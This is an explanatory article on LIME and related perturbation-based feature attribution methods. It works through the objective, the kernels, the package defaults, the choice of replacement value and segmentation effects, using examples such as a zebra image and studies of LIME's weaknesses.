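# LIME as a perturbation method and its relation to occlusion, Shapley values and gradient attributions

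## Explaining a prediction by changing the input

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The parts may be words in a review, patches of a photograph or columns in a patient's record. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one of the most widely used attribution methods. It belongs to a family of methods that change the input, run the model again and compare the outputs.

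A *black-box model* is a model that people use only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. An engineer who has every weight of a neural network may still treat it as a black box, because nobody can read the reason for a prediction from millions of weights. A customer who can only query the model over the internet has to treat it as one. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) argued in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* that treating models as black boxes is practical because users can keep the same explanation method when a better model of a different type replaces the old one.

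For a black-box model f and an input x, the output f(x) is a single number, usually the probability of one class, so a classifier with many classes needs a separate explanation for each. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives the example of an image classifier that assigned one picture probabilities of 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador. The paper presents an explanation for each of the three classes, and each explanation picks out different patches of the picture.

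These explanations are *local*, meaning that each concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset and can hide differences that matter for a single prediction. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, showed this with a classifier that separated one species of iris, versicolor, from two others. Petal size mattered most overall, but the explanation for a setosa flower was that its petals were smaller than a versicolor's, while the explanation for a virginica was that they were larger.

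Štrumbelj and Kononenko give a small example of an attribution. A simple classifier estimates whether a passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic. It starts from a survival rate of 32% and predicts 67% for one woman travelling third class. Her sex is the only value with a positive score. Third class has a negative score, and being an adult has a slightly negative one.

Such scores describe the model, which may be wrong about the world. If a model predicts flu and the word "sneeze" in the patient's record gets a high score, the score shows how the model's output varies with the record, not what causes flu. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

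### Why ask which parts mattered

A classifier can score well on examples held back from training while relying on words unrelated to the subject. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the held-back posts correctly. For one post, LIME gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. On a separate collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers also trained a version after deleting many of the words that would not carry over to other texts. Its accuracy was lower on the original test, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%, so choosing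 between the two by their original test accuracy would have favored the one that generalized worse.

The best-known experiment in the LIME paper used a deliberately flawed classifier, trained to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing which patches of each image LIME highlighted, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The group was small, but the result is evidence that attributions can help people find a flaw this severe. It is weaker evidence about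 subtle flaws, or about cases where the attribution itself is wrong.

Explaining predictions can also help detect leaked data. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the answer in both the training and validation data. Accuracy figures cannot reveal this problem, but a list of feature scores with the identification number at the top would.

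### Components, masks and the set function

Perturbation methods remove or alter part of an input, query the model again and compare the outputs. This lets them address the question "Which parts of the input were most responsible for this prediction?" (*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, 2025) without examining the model's internals. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects this reasoning with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are the same in all but one circumstance.

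An early example with neural networks is Zeiler and Fergus (2013), *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. To find out whether an image classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings, they covered parts of the picture with a grey square and watched the output. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

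To do this systematically, one first has to decide what counts as a part. The network that Zeiler and Fergus trained takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Scores for that many numbers would be unreadable, and changing a single number would seldom change the output much. So perturbation methods usually group the input into *components* and switch each one on or off as a whole. A component may be a word in a text or a column in a table. In an image it is often a superpixel, a patch of neighbouring, similar pixels. D denotes the set of all components, and d is the number of components in it.

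A *mask* z is a list of d ones and zeros, with 1 for each component that is kept and 0 for each that is removed. With four components, z = (1, 0, 1, 1) removes the second and keeps the rest. We can also write the mask as the set of kept components, here S = {1, 3, 4}.

Most models need a complete input, as Covert and colleagues point out, and a network built for 150,528 numbers cannot run on 140,000. Removing a component therefore means putting something in its place, called the *replacement value*. This may be grey or an average colour for an image patch, or a value sampled from a distribution for a table column. Text is easier to handle, since one can insert a placeholder or just delete the word.

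The choice of replacement value can change the explanation completely. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two numbers, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. If 0 replaces any removed number, removing either or both makes the output 0, and Sarpong and Commey compute an attribution of one half for each number. If 1 replaces the first number and 0 still replaces the second, removing the first has no effect because its value stays the same, so only the second affects the output. The computed attributions are then 0 for the first number and 1 for the second, although the model and input are the same.

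Once the components and their replacement values are fixed, every set S has a definite output attached to it. (If the replacements are random draws, one takes the average output over the draws.) This gives the *set function*:

u(S) = the output of f when the components in S are kept and replacement values stand in for all the others.

The two extremes are u(D), the output on the unchanged input, which equals f(x), and u(∅), the output when every component has been replaced. For a given choice of components and replacements, the values of u contain everything a perturbation method can reveal about the prediction.

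Each component is either kept or removed, so d components give 2ᵈ possible masks. Four components give 16 masks and 20 give 1,048,576. With 50, a modest number of patches for a photograph, a computer making a thousand queries a second would need more than 35,000 years to try every mask. Removing components one at a time needs only d altered inputs. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter account of the same work, Covert and colleagues note that computing LIME's linear model exactly would require the values for all 2ᵈ masks. In practice, LIME uses a sample of them.

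Even someone who had the whole table of u could not take in its 2ᵈ numbers. An attribution reduces them to d scores, and there is more than one reasonable way to do this. Covert and colleagues use this idea to fit 26 explanation methods into one scheme, where the methods differ in how they remove components, which output they track and how they summarise the results.

### Querying and differentiating

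The main alternative to querying a model on changed inputs is to use its *gradient*. The gradient of f at x has one entry for each number in the input, giving the rate at which the output changes when that number alone increases by a tiny amount. If the entry for a pixel is 0.5, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.005. As Baehrens and colleagues explain, the sign of an entry gives the direction of the change and its size gives the strength. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the entries for every pixel of an image in a single backward pass through the network, which takes far less computation than thousands of queries. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes gradient methods, which need access to the model's internals, from perturbation methods such as LIME, which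 need only inputs and outputs. Gradient methods also need a differentiable model, and many models, such as decision trees, are not differentiable. Baehrens and colleagues instead fitted a smooth approximation to the classifier's outputs and differentiated that, which helps only as far as the approximation is good. The two approaches can also give different results, because a gradient describes an infinitesimal change around x, whereas greying out a patch moves the input a long way, and a function can be flat at x but drop steeply farther away.

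### From single removals to LIME

Perturbation methods for arbitrary classifiers were in use before LIME. Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe two from 2008, one by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and one by Lemaire and colleagues. Both scored a feature by the difference between the original prediction and the average prediction when only that feature varied. Štrumbelj and Kononenko objected to varying features one at a time, using the example of "1 OR 1", which equals 1. If either value is hidden, the result is still 1 because of the other value, so each value gets a score of zero. But if both are hidden, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability that the result is 1 falls to three quarters, so the two values together do affect the result.

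Their remedy was to examine all subsets of the features. In a 2009 version they trained a new classifier for each subset. By 2010 they filled in the missing values at random instead of retraining, and they estimated the scores from a sample of subsets because d features have 2ᵈ subsets.

LIME, published in 2016, switches off random combinations of an input's components, records the black-box model's output for each altered input, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to inputs closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged the earlier perturbation work and presented LIME as a more general framework that also limits the number of components in an explanation so that a person can read it. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counts 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025 and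 surveys variants meant to fix its faults, such as scores that change from one run to the next.

### An image with a zebra in it

The "1 OR 1" problem has a visual counterpart that is small enough to work through by hand. Take an image divided into four segments. Segments 1, 2 and 3 each show part of a zebra, and segment 4 shows grass. An invented classifier gives the image a zebra score of 0.9 if at least one zebra segment is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Grey replaces any segment that is removed. The set function is then:

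- u(S) = 0.9 if S contains at least one of the segments 1, 2 and 3
- u(S) = 0.1 if S contains none of them

Of the 16 possible masks, all give 0.9 except the one that removes everything and the one that keeps only the grass. Any one zebra segment is enough for the high output, and no particular one is necessary. Going from a fully grey image to the original raises the output by 0.8. What attribution score should each of the four segments get?

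## How LIME builds an explanation, step by step

For the zebra image, LIME's default settings give each of the three zebra segments a score of about 0.05 and the grass a score slightly below zero. These scores are small compared with the 0.8 rise in the output from the fully grey image to the original. They are small because of how LIME weights the altered images before it fits its linear model.

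### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x as the solution of an optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here g is a *surrogate*, a model simple enough for a person to read, and G is a family of surrogates, such as linear models or decision trees. "Argmin" means the member of G that minimizes the expression after it. The surrogate's input is a mask, so it can use only whether each component is present. L measures how badly g reproduces the outputs of f near x, and the *proximity kernel* π_x determines what counts as near. Ω(g) measures how complicated the surrogate is, for instance by the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model. Without Ω, the best surrogate might have hundreds of coefficients, too many for a person to understand.

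Ribeiro and colleagues use linear surrogates throughout their experiments. With an intercept, which the software also fits, such a surrogate is

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

The intercept w₀ is the surrogate's prediction when every component is missing, and keeping component i adds wᵢ to the prediction. The coefficients w₁ to w_d are the attribution scores.

For L, LIME uses a weighted sum of squared errors over the sampled masks:

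L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · [f(h(x, z)) − g(z)]²

In this formula, h(x, z) is the altered input that corresponds to the mask z, in the notation of Knab and colleagues. If the surrogate's output differs from the model's by 0.2, the squared error is 0.04. The weight π_x(z) multiplies that error, so it adds 0.04 to the sum when the weight is 1 and 0.004 when the weight is 0.1.

The weight falls exponentially with the square of the distance D between the altered input and the original:

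π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The number σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. *lime tabular*, the package's code for tables, uses the square root of the kernel above, with the *bandwidth* ν in place of σ, which equals exp(−D² / 2ν²). The two kernels agree when σ is √2 times ν, so a reader who copies a width from the 2016 formula into the package gets a wider neighbourhood than the formula describes. In the package's version, an input at distance ν has a weight of 0.61 and an input at distance 2ν has a weight of 0.14.

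### From masks to scores

LIME first divides the input into components, which for the zebra image are the four segments. It then draws masks at random. The image version keeps each component with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so all 16 masks of the zebra image are equally likely. Next, LIME turns each mask into an image the classifier can accept. For z = (0, 1, 0, 1), it leaves segments 2 and 4 unchanged and covers segments 1 and 3 with grey. The classifier's output for that image is 0.9, because one zebra segment is still visible.

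These queries take up much of the computing time. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Inception, a large image network of the time, took around ten minutes.

Each altered image then gets a weight. For images the package measures distance between masks, comparing each mask with the mask of all ones that stands for the original. It uses the *cosine distance*, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows. As Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, point out, this distance depends only on how many components are missing. If s of d components are missing, it equals 1 − √(1 − s/d). With four segments and the default bandwidth of 0.25, the weights are:

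| Segments removed | Number of masks | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0003 |

The last step is the fit. Weighted least squares over all 16 masks gives

g(z) = 0.795 + 0.049 (z₁ + z₂ + z₃) − 0.005 z₄

Only two masks produce the low output of 0.1, the one that keeps nothing and the one that keeps only the grass. Together they carry 1.7% of the total weight, so they have little effect on the surrogate's fit. The surrogate predicts 0.79 for the fully grey image, where the classifier outputs 0.1. It is much closer for the original image, predicting 0.94 where the classifier outputs 0.9.

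The negative score for grass is an artefact, since the classifier's output does not depend on that segment. The mask that keeps only grass has about 400 times the weight of the mask that keeps nothing. Nearly all the weight on low outputs therefore falls on an image that contains grass, so the regression attributes a little of the drop to grass.

According to the LIME package's documentation, the fitting routine returns the coefficients sorted by absolute size, the intercept, the surrogate's prediction for the original input, and R², which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit. For the zebra image it is about 0.12, a clear sign that a weighted sum of segments describes this classifier poorly. Users of the image version can easily miss this, because they normally look at a picture with the highest-scoring superpixels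 highlighted, usually five.

### Choosing which components to report

An image with 100 superpixels would get 100 coefficients, too many to read. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore allow at most K non-zero coefficients by setting Ω to infinity for any surrogate with more. Finding the best K superpixels exactly would be impractical, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 superpixels out of 100, and each choice would need its own fit.

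As a shortcut, LIME chooses components with the *Lasso*, a regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. When it is high, the model has no components, and as it falls, they enter a few at a time. LIME lowers the penalty until the model has K components. It then discards the Lasso's coefficients, which the penalty has pulled towards zero, and fits new ones to the chosen components by weighted least squares.

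The package no longer does this unless the user asks for it. By default, if the user wants six or fewer components, it adds them to the model one at a time. If the user wants more, it fits all components at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. Text and table explanations keep ten components by default. The limit for images is 100,000, far above the number of superpixels in a typical image, so in effect every superpixel stays in the fit.

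The final coefficients come from weighted *ridge regression*, which minimises

Σ π_x(z) · [f(h(x, z)) − g(z)]² + λ (w₁² + … + w_d²)

with λ = 1. The ridge penalty makes coefficients smaller without setting them to zero, and at this strength it hardly matters. The first sum grows with the number of samples, and there are thousands of those, while the penalty stays the same. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on a linear model with 5,000 samples per run. The coefficients with λ = 1 were indistinguishable from those without a penalty, and shrinkage became visible when λ was 1,000. In the zebra example, with 1,000 sampled masks, the penalty lowers the score of each zebra segment by about 1%.

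### Three versions of the same procedure

The package has separate versions for images, text and tables. They share the regression and differ in almost everything that comes before it.

| | Images | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | superpixel | distinct word | column |
| Replacement value | average colour of the superpixel | nothing (the word disappears) | value from another range |
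| Sampling of masks | each superpixel stays with probability 1/2 | random number of deletions, then random words | each column stays in its range with probability of about 1/4 |
| Samples | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Bandwidth ν | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √d |
| Components in the final fit | all | 10 | 10 |

**Images.** The package finds superpixels with the quickshift algorithm, which groups pixels that are close in both colour and position. It fills each removed superpixel with its average colour, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used grey. Users can choose a fixed colour instead.

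The text version of LIME first draws the number of words to delete, with every number from 1 to d equally likely, and then draws which words to delete. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes this scheme, which is close to the one in the original LIME paper. The image version instead flips a coin for each superpixel, which produces very different samples. In a text with 100 distinct words, one sample in ten has ten or fewer words missing. In an image with 100 superpixels, the chance that ten or fewer are missing is below one in 10¹⁶, and nearly all the altered images have about half their superpixels replaced. The image version therefore provides almost no direct information about small changes to a picture, however heavily the kernel would weight them.

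When LIME deletes a word from a text, it deletes every occurrence by default. If "good" appears ten times in a review, all ten are removed together and "good" gets a single score. This suits a classifier that only counts words. For a classifier that uses word order, the documentation recommends a setting that treats each position as a separate component and replaces a deleted word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ". The same word can then get a different score in each place it appears.

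The text code's default bandwidth is 25, a hundred times the image default. But the text code also multiplies the cosine distance by 100 before applying the kernel, so the two defaults are equivalent, as Mardaoui and Garreau note.

**Tables.** A number in a table has no obvious "off" state, so the package cuts each numerical column into four ranges, or *bins*, each holding about a quarter of the training data. Suppose the cuts for age fall at 28, 39 and 52, and the person is 45. For each sample, LIME draws one of the four bins at random, then draws an age within it from a bell curve fitted to the training data in that bin and cut off at the bin's edges. The mask has a 1 for age if LIME draws the bin from 39 to 52, and a 0 otherwise. The explanation gives a score to "age between 39 and 52". For a categorical column such as occupation, the package draws a category according to its frequency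 in the training data and sets the mask to 1 if the category matches the original.

So a value can change even when its component in the mask is 1. The sampled person may be 41 instead of 45. Even when every component is 1, the average output over such samples can differ from f(x), and u(D) is then no longer the prediction the user wanted to explain. Garreau and von Luxburg also point out that LIME samples in the same way for any two people whose values all fall into the same bins. It therefore gives them the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the model's predictions for them differ. A person just across a bin boundary can get a completely different explanation.

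The samples also lie far from the original. With ten columns, an average sample has only two or three values in their original bins. The kernel does little to correct for this. A mask's squared Euclidean distance from the mask of all ones is the number of columns that changed bin, and the default bandwidth grows with the total number of columns. (Garreau and von Luxburg give the bandwidth as √(0.75d), but the code multiplies √d by 0.75.) A sample in which every column has changed bin therefore has a weight of exp(−1/1.125), or 0.41, however many columns the table has. Tabular LIME is thus only loosely local, because it compares the input's ranges with the rest of the training data.

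The tabular kernel has the advantage of keeping columns independent of one another in the weighted sample, because every column that changes bin multiplies the weight by the same factor. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that a column the model never uses then gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. The grass in the zebra image got a non-zero score because the cosine kernel lacks this property.

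Other implementations of LIME use different defaults. Captum's *Lime*, which is for PyTorch neural networks, draws 25 samples, replaces removed parts with zeros and measures cosine distance between the inputs themselves, with a kernel width of 1. Its default surrogate is a Lasso with a penalty of 1, which is unsuitable when the output is a probability. In the library Captum uses, a Lasso leaves every coefficient at zero unless some component's covariance with the output exceeds the penalty. The covariance between a component that is either 0 or 1 and a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so every score is zero until the user lowers the penalty. Anyone reporting a LIME result needs to say which implementation and settings produced it.

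### What the original demonstrations establish

Ribeiro and colleagues argued for LIME mainly by showing that it helped people find faults, as with the newsgroup classifier and the one that recognised wolves by snow. In one experiment, crowd workers who were not machine-learning experts saw explanations from the original newsgroup classifier and the cleaned version side by side, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each worker saw at most six posts, with six highlighted words per post, and 100 workers took part in each condition. They were good at finding the better classifier, even though the other one had higher test accuracy. They also did well with explanations from a simpler method, which removes the most influential words one after another until the prediction changes. LIME did better than that method, but much of the benefit came from seeing any reasonable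 list of influential words.

Ribeiro and colleagues also found that workers did considerably better with posts chosen by *submodular pick* than with random posts. This procedure collects the explanations of many inputs and selects a few inputs that together cover the most important words. It adds one input at a time, always the one that contributes the most new coverage, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

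In another experiment, workers repaired the worse classifier. Ten people each looked at explanations for ten posts and marked words that the classifier should not use. For each person, the researchers deleted the marked words and retrained the classifier, then showed the new classifier's explanations to five more people. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages, which the workers never saw, rose over the rounds. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, and with submodular pick the three rounds removed about 200 words.

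These tasks suited the method because the workers had to spot irrelevant words, and anyone can tell that "Host" has nothing to do with religion. A layperson could not judge a list of influential blood measurements in the same way. The experiments also measured whether people made better decisions, which can happen even if many individual scores are wrong, as long as the irrelevant words that most influence the model appear near the top.

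Another weakness of the husky study is that it had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without seeing the explanations. The same students answered the same questions about the same ten photographs before and after seeing them, and some might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25, which is probably too large an increase to be due only to the second look, but the two effects cannot be separated. The study also did not include a reliable classifier, so it does not show whether explanations would have made students distrust a model that deserved their trust.

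### Where a linear surrogate fails

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. First, some behaviour cannot be expressed in terms of the chosen components. In their example, a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", but the tone is a property of the whole picture, so no set of superpixel scores can represent the model's rule. Second, f may be strongly non-linear even close to x, in which case no linear surrogate is faithful. They suggested measuring the surrogate's fit on the perturbed samples, showing this fit to the user, and using it to choose between families of surrogate.

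Researchers have since tried many other surrogates, including if-then rules, Bayesian linear models and decision trees. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) proposed a hybrid of a decision tree and a neural network. An ordinary decision tree sends each input left or right at a series of sharp thresholds. Their method trains such a tree on the perturbed samples, then converts it into a small neural network that replaces each threshold with a smooth curve. This network is differentiable, so gradient-based training can adjust all the splits together to reduce LIME's weighted squared error.

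Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested the idea on eight tabular datasets, with a neural network of four hidden layers as the black-box model. The neural tree had a higher R² than the linear surrogate on seven of them. On California Housing, a dataset of house prices, R² rose from 0.297 to 0.960. An ordinary decision tree already reached 0.890, so most of the gain came from giving up linearity. The exception was Ames Housing, where the linear surrogate reached 0.865 and the neural tree 0.713. No surrogate fitted well on every dataset, and on Wine even the neural tree reached only 0.518.

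The better fit can come with less consistent explanations. On Digits, a dataset of handwritten numerals, the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs was 0.980 for the linear surrogate and 0.816 for the neural tree, where 1 means all explanations point in the same direction. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute this to the tree's greater expressive power and don't see it as a sign of inferiority, but it is still a problem for a user who runs the method twice and gets two different explanations.

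For the zebra image, a tree could reproduce the classifier perfectly by checking whether segment 1 is visible, then segment 2 if it isn't, then segment 3 if neither is. Its R² would be 1, compared with 0.12 for the linear surrogate. But the tree has to check one segment first, and the classifier responds to all three in the same way, so the segment at the top depends on the random sample. The linear surrogate fits poorly but gives the three segments equal scores once the sample is large enough.

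## How the input is divided and what replaces the removed parts

The scores from any perturbation method depend on how it divides the input into components and what it replaces the removed ones with. Most models cannot run on an incomplete input, so the method usually has to supply a replacement.

The zebra image shows how much the division matters. With the animal split across three segments, each zebra segment got a score of about 0.05, because any one of them was enough for the classifier. If the whole zebra were a single segment, with the same classifier, photograph and grey fill, the image would have two components, zebra and grass, and the classifier's output would be exactly 0.1 + 0.8z₁. A linear surrogate can reproduce that perfectly, so R² would be 1, the zebra's score would be 0.8 and the grass's score would be zero.

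### Dividing the input

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared four superpixel algorithms on microscope images of blood cells. They trained a network to recognise cells infected with malaria, and it classified 96.4% of the test images correctly. In 100 images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of the parasite, they marked the relevant area by hand. For the 85 cells that the network recognised as infected, they compared the marked area with LIME's highest-scoring superpixel using the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the area that two regions share by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that do not overlap.

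| Algorithm | How it groups pixels | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default | moves each pixel towards the nearest dense cluster | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | joins neighbours that differ little | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | as above | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | clusters pixels around evenly spaced centres | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact-Watershed | spreads out from seed points, favouring nearby pixels | 0.98 | 0.01 |

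The researchers tuned every algorithm except the default Quickshift to maximise the same overlap. Tuning alone raised Quickshift from 0.52 to 0.89, so most of the gap between LIME's default and the best result came from settings rather than the choice of algorithm. The overlap also measures agreement with a person rather than with the network, so a correct explanation would have scored badly if the network had relied on a stain elsewhere in the image. Schallner and colleagues warn that Compact-Watershed, which produces small, uniform superpixels, might do worse where the important features are large and irregular. They had planned a second test on tobacco plants, but dropped it when the network's test accuracy was 50%.

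Automatic segmentation follows colour boundaries, which may not match the boundaries of objects. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021), in *LIMEcraft*, list cases where it fails: zebra stripes, objects partly hidden behind others, and X-rays in which different organs have nearly the same brightness. Their tool lets a user draw an outline or upload a mask, then divides the inside and outside separately so that no superpixel crosses the outline. The scores then refer to things the user can name, such as a skin lesion. But the outline also builds the user's assumptions into the explanation. If a model relies on the contrast between a lesion and the skin around it, no component corresponds to that contrast.

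Even when a superpixel outlines a feature perfectly, its score shows only where the feature is. The same researchers examined a skin-lesion classifier that was 64.6% accurate over seven classes. The classifier gave one image a 55% probability of being a mole. When they recoloured the lesion, the prediction changed to benign keratosis, at 99.8%. When they removed the hairs, the probability of a mole fell to 34% and melanoma became the most likely class. Covering the lesion would have removed its colour, shape and texture together, so a superpixel score could not have shown that colour mattered this much. However, this was a single image and a fairly weak classifier.

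The number of components also affects the explanation. *Interpreting anomaly detection of SDSS spectra* (Ortiz and Boquien, 2025) adapted LIME to the spectra of galaxies, which record brightness at each wavelength. A spectrum has narrow peaks (emission lines) on top of a smoother background (the continuum). When a spectrum was cut into 11 equal segments, the weights covered broad stretches and did not isolate any particular feature. With 943 segments, the weights were mostly noise, partly because the regression had so many coefficients to estimate. With 111 segments, the weights were easier to interpret.

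### Grey, average colours, blur and deletion

A fixed colour is the simplest replacement value. In many image models, a value of zero means grey rather than black, because the model first subtracts an average grey from every pixel.

Covering part of an image with grey hides what was there, but it can also make the image *off-distribution*, meaning unlike the data the model was trained on. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives the example of a photograph that a classifier labelled "freight car" with a probability of 0.83. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.39. Greying out random superpixels of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. The larger drop is more likely due to the network never having seen a photograph with large grey holes in it than to the background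 mattering more than the car.

The same researchers recorded the network's top prediction for 100,000 of LIME's greyed-out images, made from 200 photographs. About a fifth of the predictions were for three of the 1,000 possible classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood, a mushroom that grows in grey clumps. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes the same problem with blacked-out pixels, which push predictions towards unrelated classes. In its experiments this made LIME's explanations inconsistent and impossible to tell from random ones.

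By default, LIME fills each removed superpixel in an image with its own average colour, which usually changes the image less than black does. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) calls this "mean-filled", as opposed to "zero-filled" with black. The fill turns a superpixel of black and white stripes flat grey, but leaves a plain beige one almost unchanged. If the fill equals the original, the altered image is the same whether zᵢ is 1 or 0, so the component's true effect in the regression is zero for any model. Superpixel algorithms group pixels of similar colour, so the fill is likely to be close to the original.

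In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) describe a photograph of a sticking plaster, in the class "band-aid", for which the fill seems to fail. LIME with its default fill did not rank the plaster's superpixel as the most important, although the network's gradients suggested that it influenced the prediction. They tried eight fixed fills, including black, the average colour of the whole image, the average of the neighbouring superpixels and several medians, and none put the plaster first. A fill may fail because it resembles the original or because the outline of the hole reveals what was in it.

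Blurring keeps the colours natural but leaves large shapes visible. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 photographs from edge to edge, and the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Covert and colleagues therefore argue that blurring does not fully remove anything. In their definition, a component is removed only if the output no longer depends on its original value. LIME for tables fails this test because it replaces a value with one from a different range, which still carries information about the original. By the same reasoning, LIME's average-colour fill fails because the average is calculated from the pixels it is meant to remove.

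Ortiz and Boquien scaled each spectrum so that its median brightness was 1, which made 1.0 a natural neutral value. Replacing segments with a flat 1.0 gave sensible explanations, while values of 0.8 or 1.2 produced spurious weights in the continuum. Replacing a segment with its own average brightness highlighted sharp lines and gave little weight to the continuum, as one would expect if flat stretches barely change when averaged. This method also produced a peak at a wavelength where data were missing.

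The researchers preferred to multiply the brightness in a segment by 0.9. The explanations looked much the same with factors of 0.6 and 1.2, and the altered spectra stayed close to the model's training data. However, dimming a spectral line by a tenth doesn't remove it, so the scores describe the model's response to a modest change, not to the line's absence. The researchers also made the comparison by eye, on a handful of spectra.

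When LIME deletes a word from a text, a classifier that only counts words still gets an ordinary input. For a model that processes whole sentences, deletion can break the grammar or leave a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Deleting "not" from "not good" turns a complaint into praise, so the score for "not" measures the difference between two reviews with opposite meanings. Some image models also allow parts of the input to be deleted rather than replaced. A *vision transformer* processes an image as a sequence of small patches, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports that leaving out a region's patches greatly reduces the bias that blacking out its pixels causes.

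### Averaging over the data

A method can try many realistic values for the missing features, instead of a single fill, and average the model's outputs. It can draw these values from the *marginal* distribution, which is how the missing features vary over the whole dataset, by copying them from randomly chosen rows. It can also draw them from the *conditional* distribution, which is how they vary among rows that have the same values for the kept features.

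An invented example shows the difference. A model's output is a person's income, f(x) = x₁. A second column, x₂, holds the rent the person pays, which the model ignores. Both columns follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. For a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the set function is:

| Columns kept | u(S), marginal | u(S), conditional |
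|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| income | 1 | 1 |
| rent | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional distribution, knowing the rent makes a high income likely, so the average output rises to 0.8. Each column's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the columns can be added. Income gets 1 and rent gets 0 with marginal draws, but with conditional draws income gets 0.6 and rent gets 0.4, although the model never uses the rent.

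Covert and colleagues argue that the conditional average is the right one in principle. A classifier's output is an estimate of the probability of a label given all the features. They propose to read u(S) in the same way, as the probability of the label given only the features in S. The laws of probability then fix its value:

P(label | kept) = Σ P(label | kept, rest) · P(rest | kept)

The sum runs over every possible set of values for the missing features. The first factor is the model's output on the completed input. The second factor is how common that completion is among inputs with the same kept features. The sum is therefore the average of f over the conditional distribution. Covert and colleagues prove that, for given data, this is the only way of removing features that satisfies both the addition rule for probabilities and Bayes' rule. Their proof covers classifiers and models that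 predict a number.

Other fills would be correct only if the data were different. A grey fill would be correct if every hidden patch were always grey, and the random fills that Štrumbelj and Kononenko used would be correct if all features were independent and every value equally likely.

The argument also shows when a single default value is good enough. It takes two approximations:

E[f(kept, rest) | kept] ≈ E[f(kept, rest)] ≈ f(kept, E[rest])

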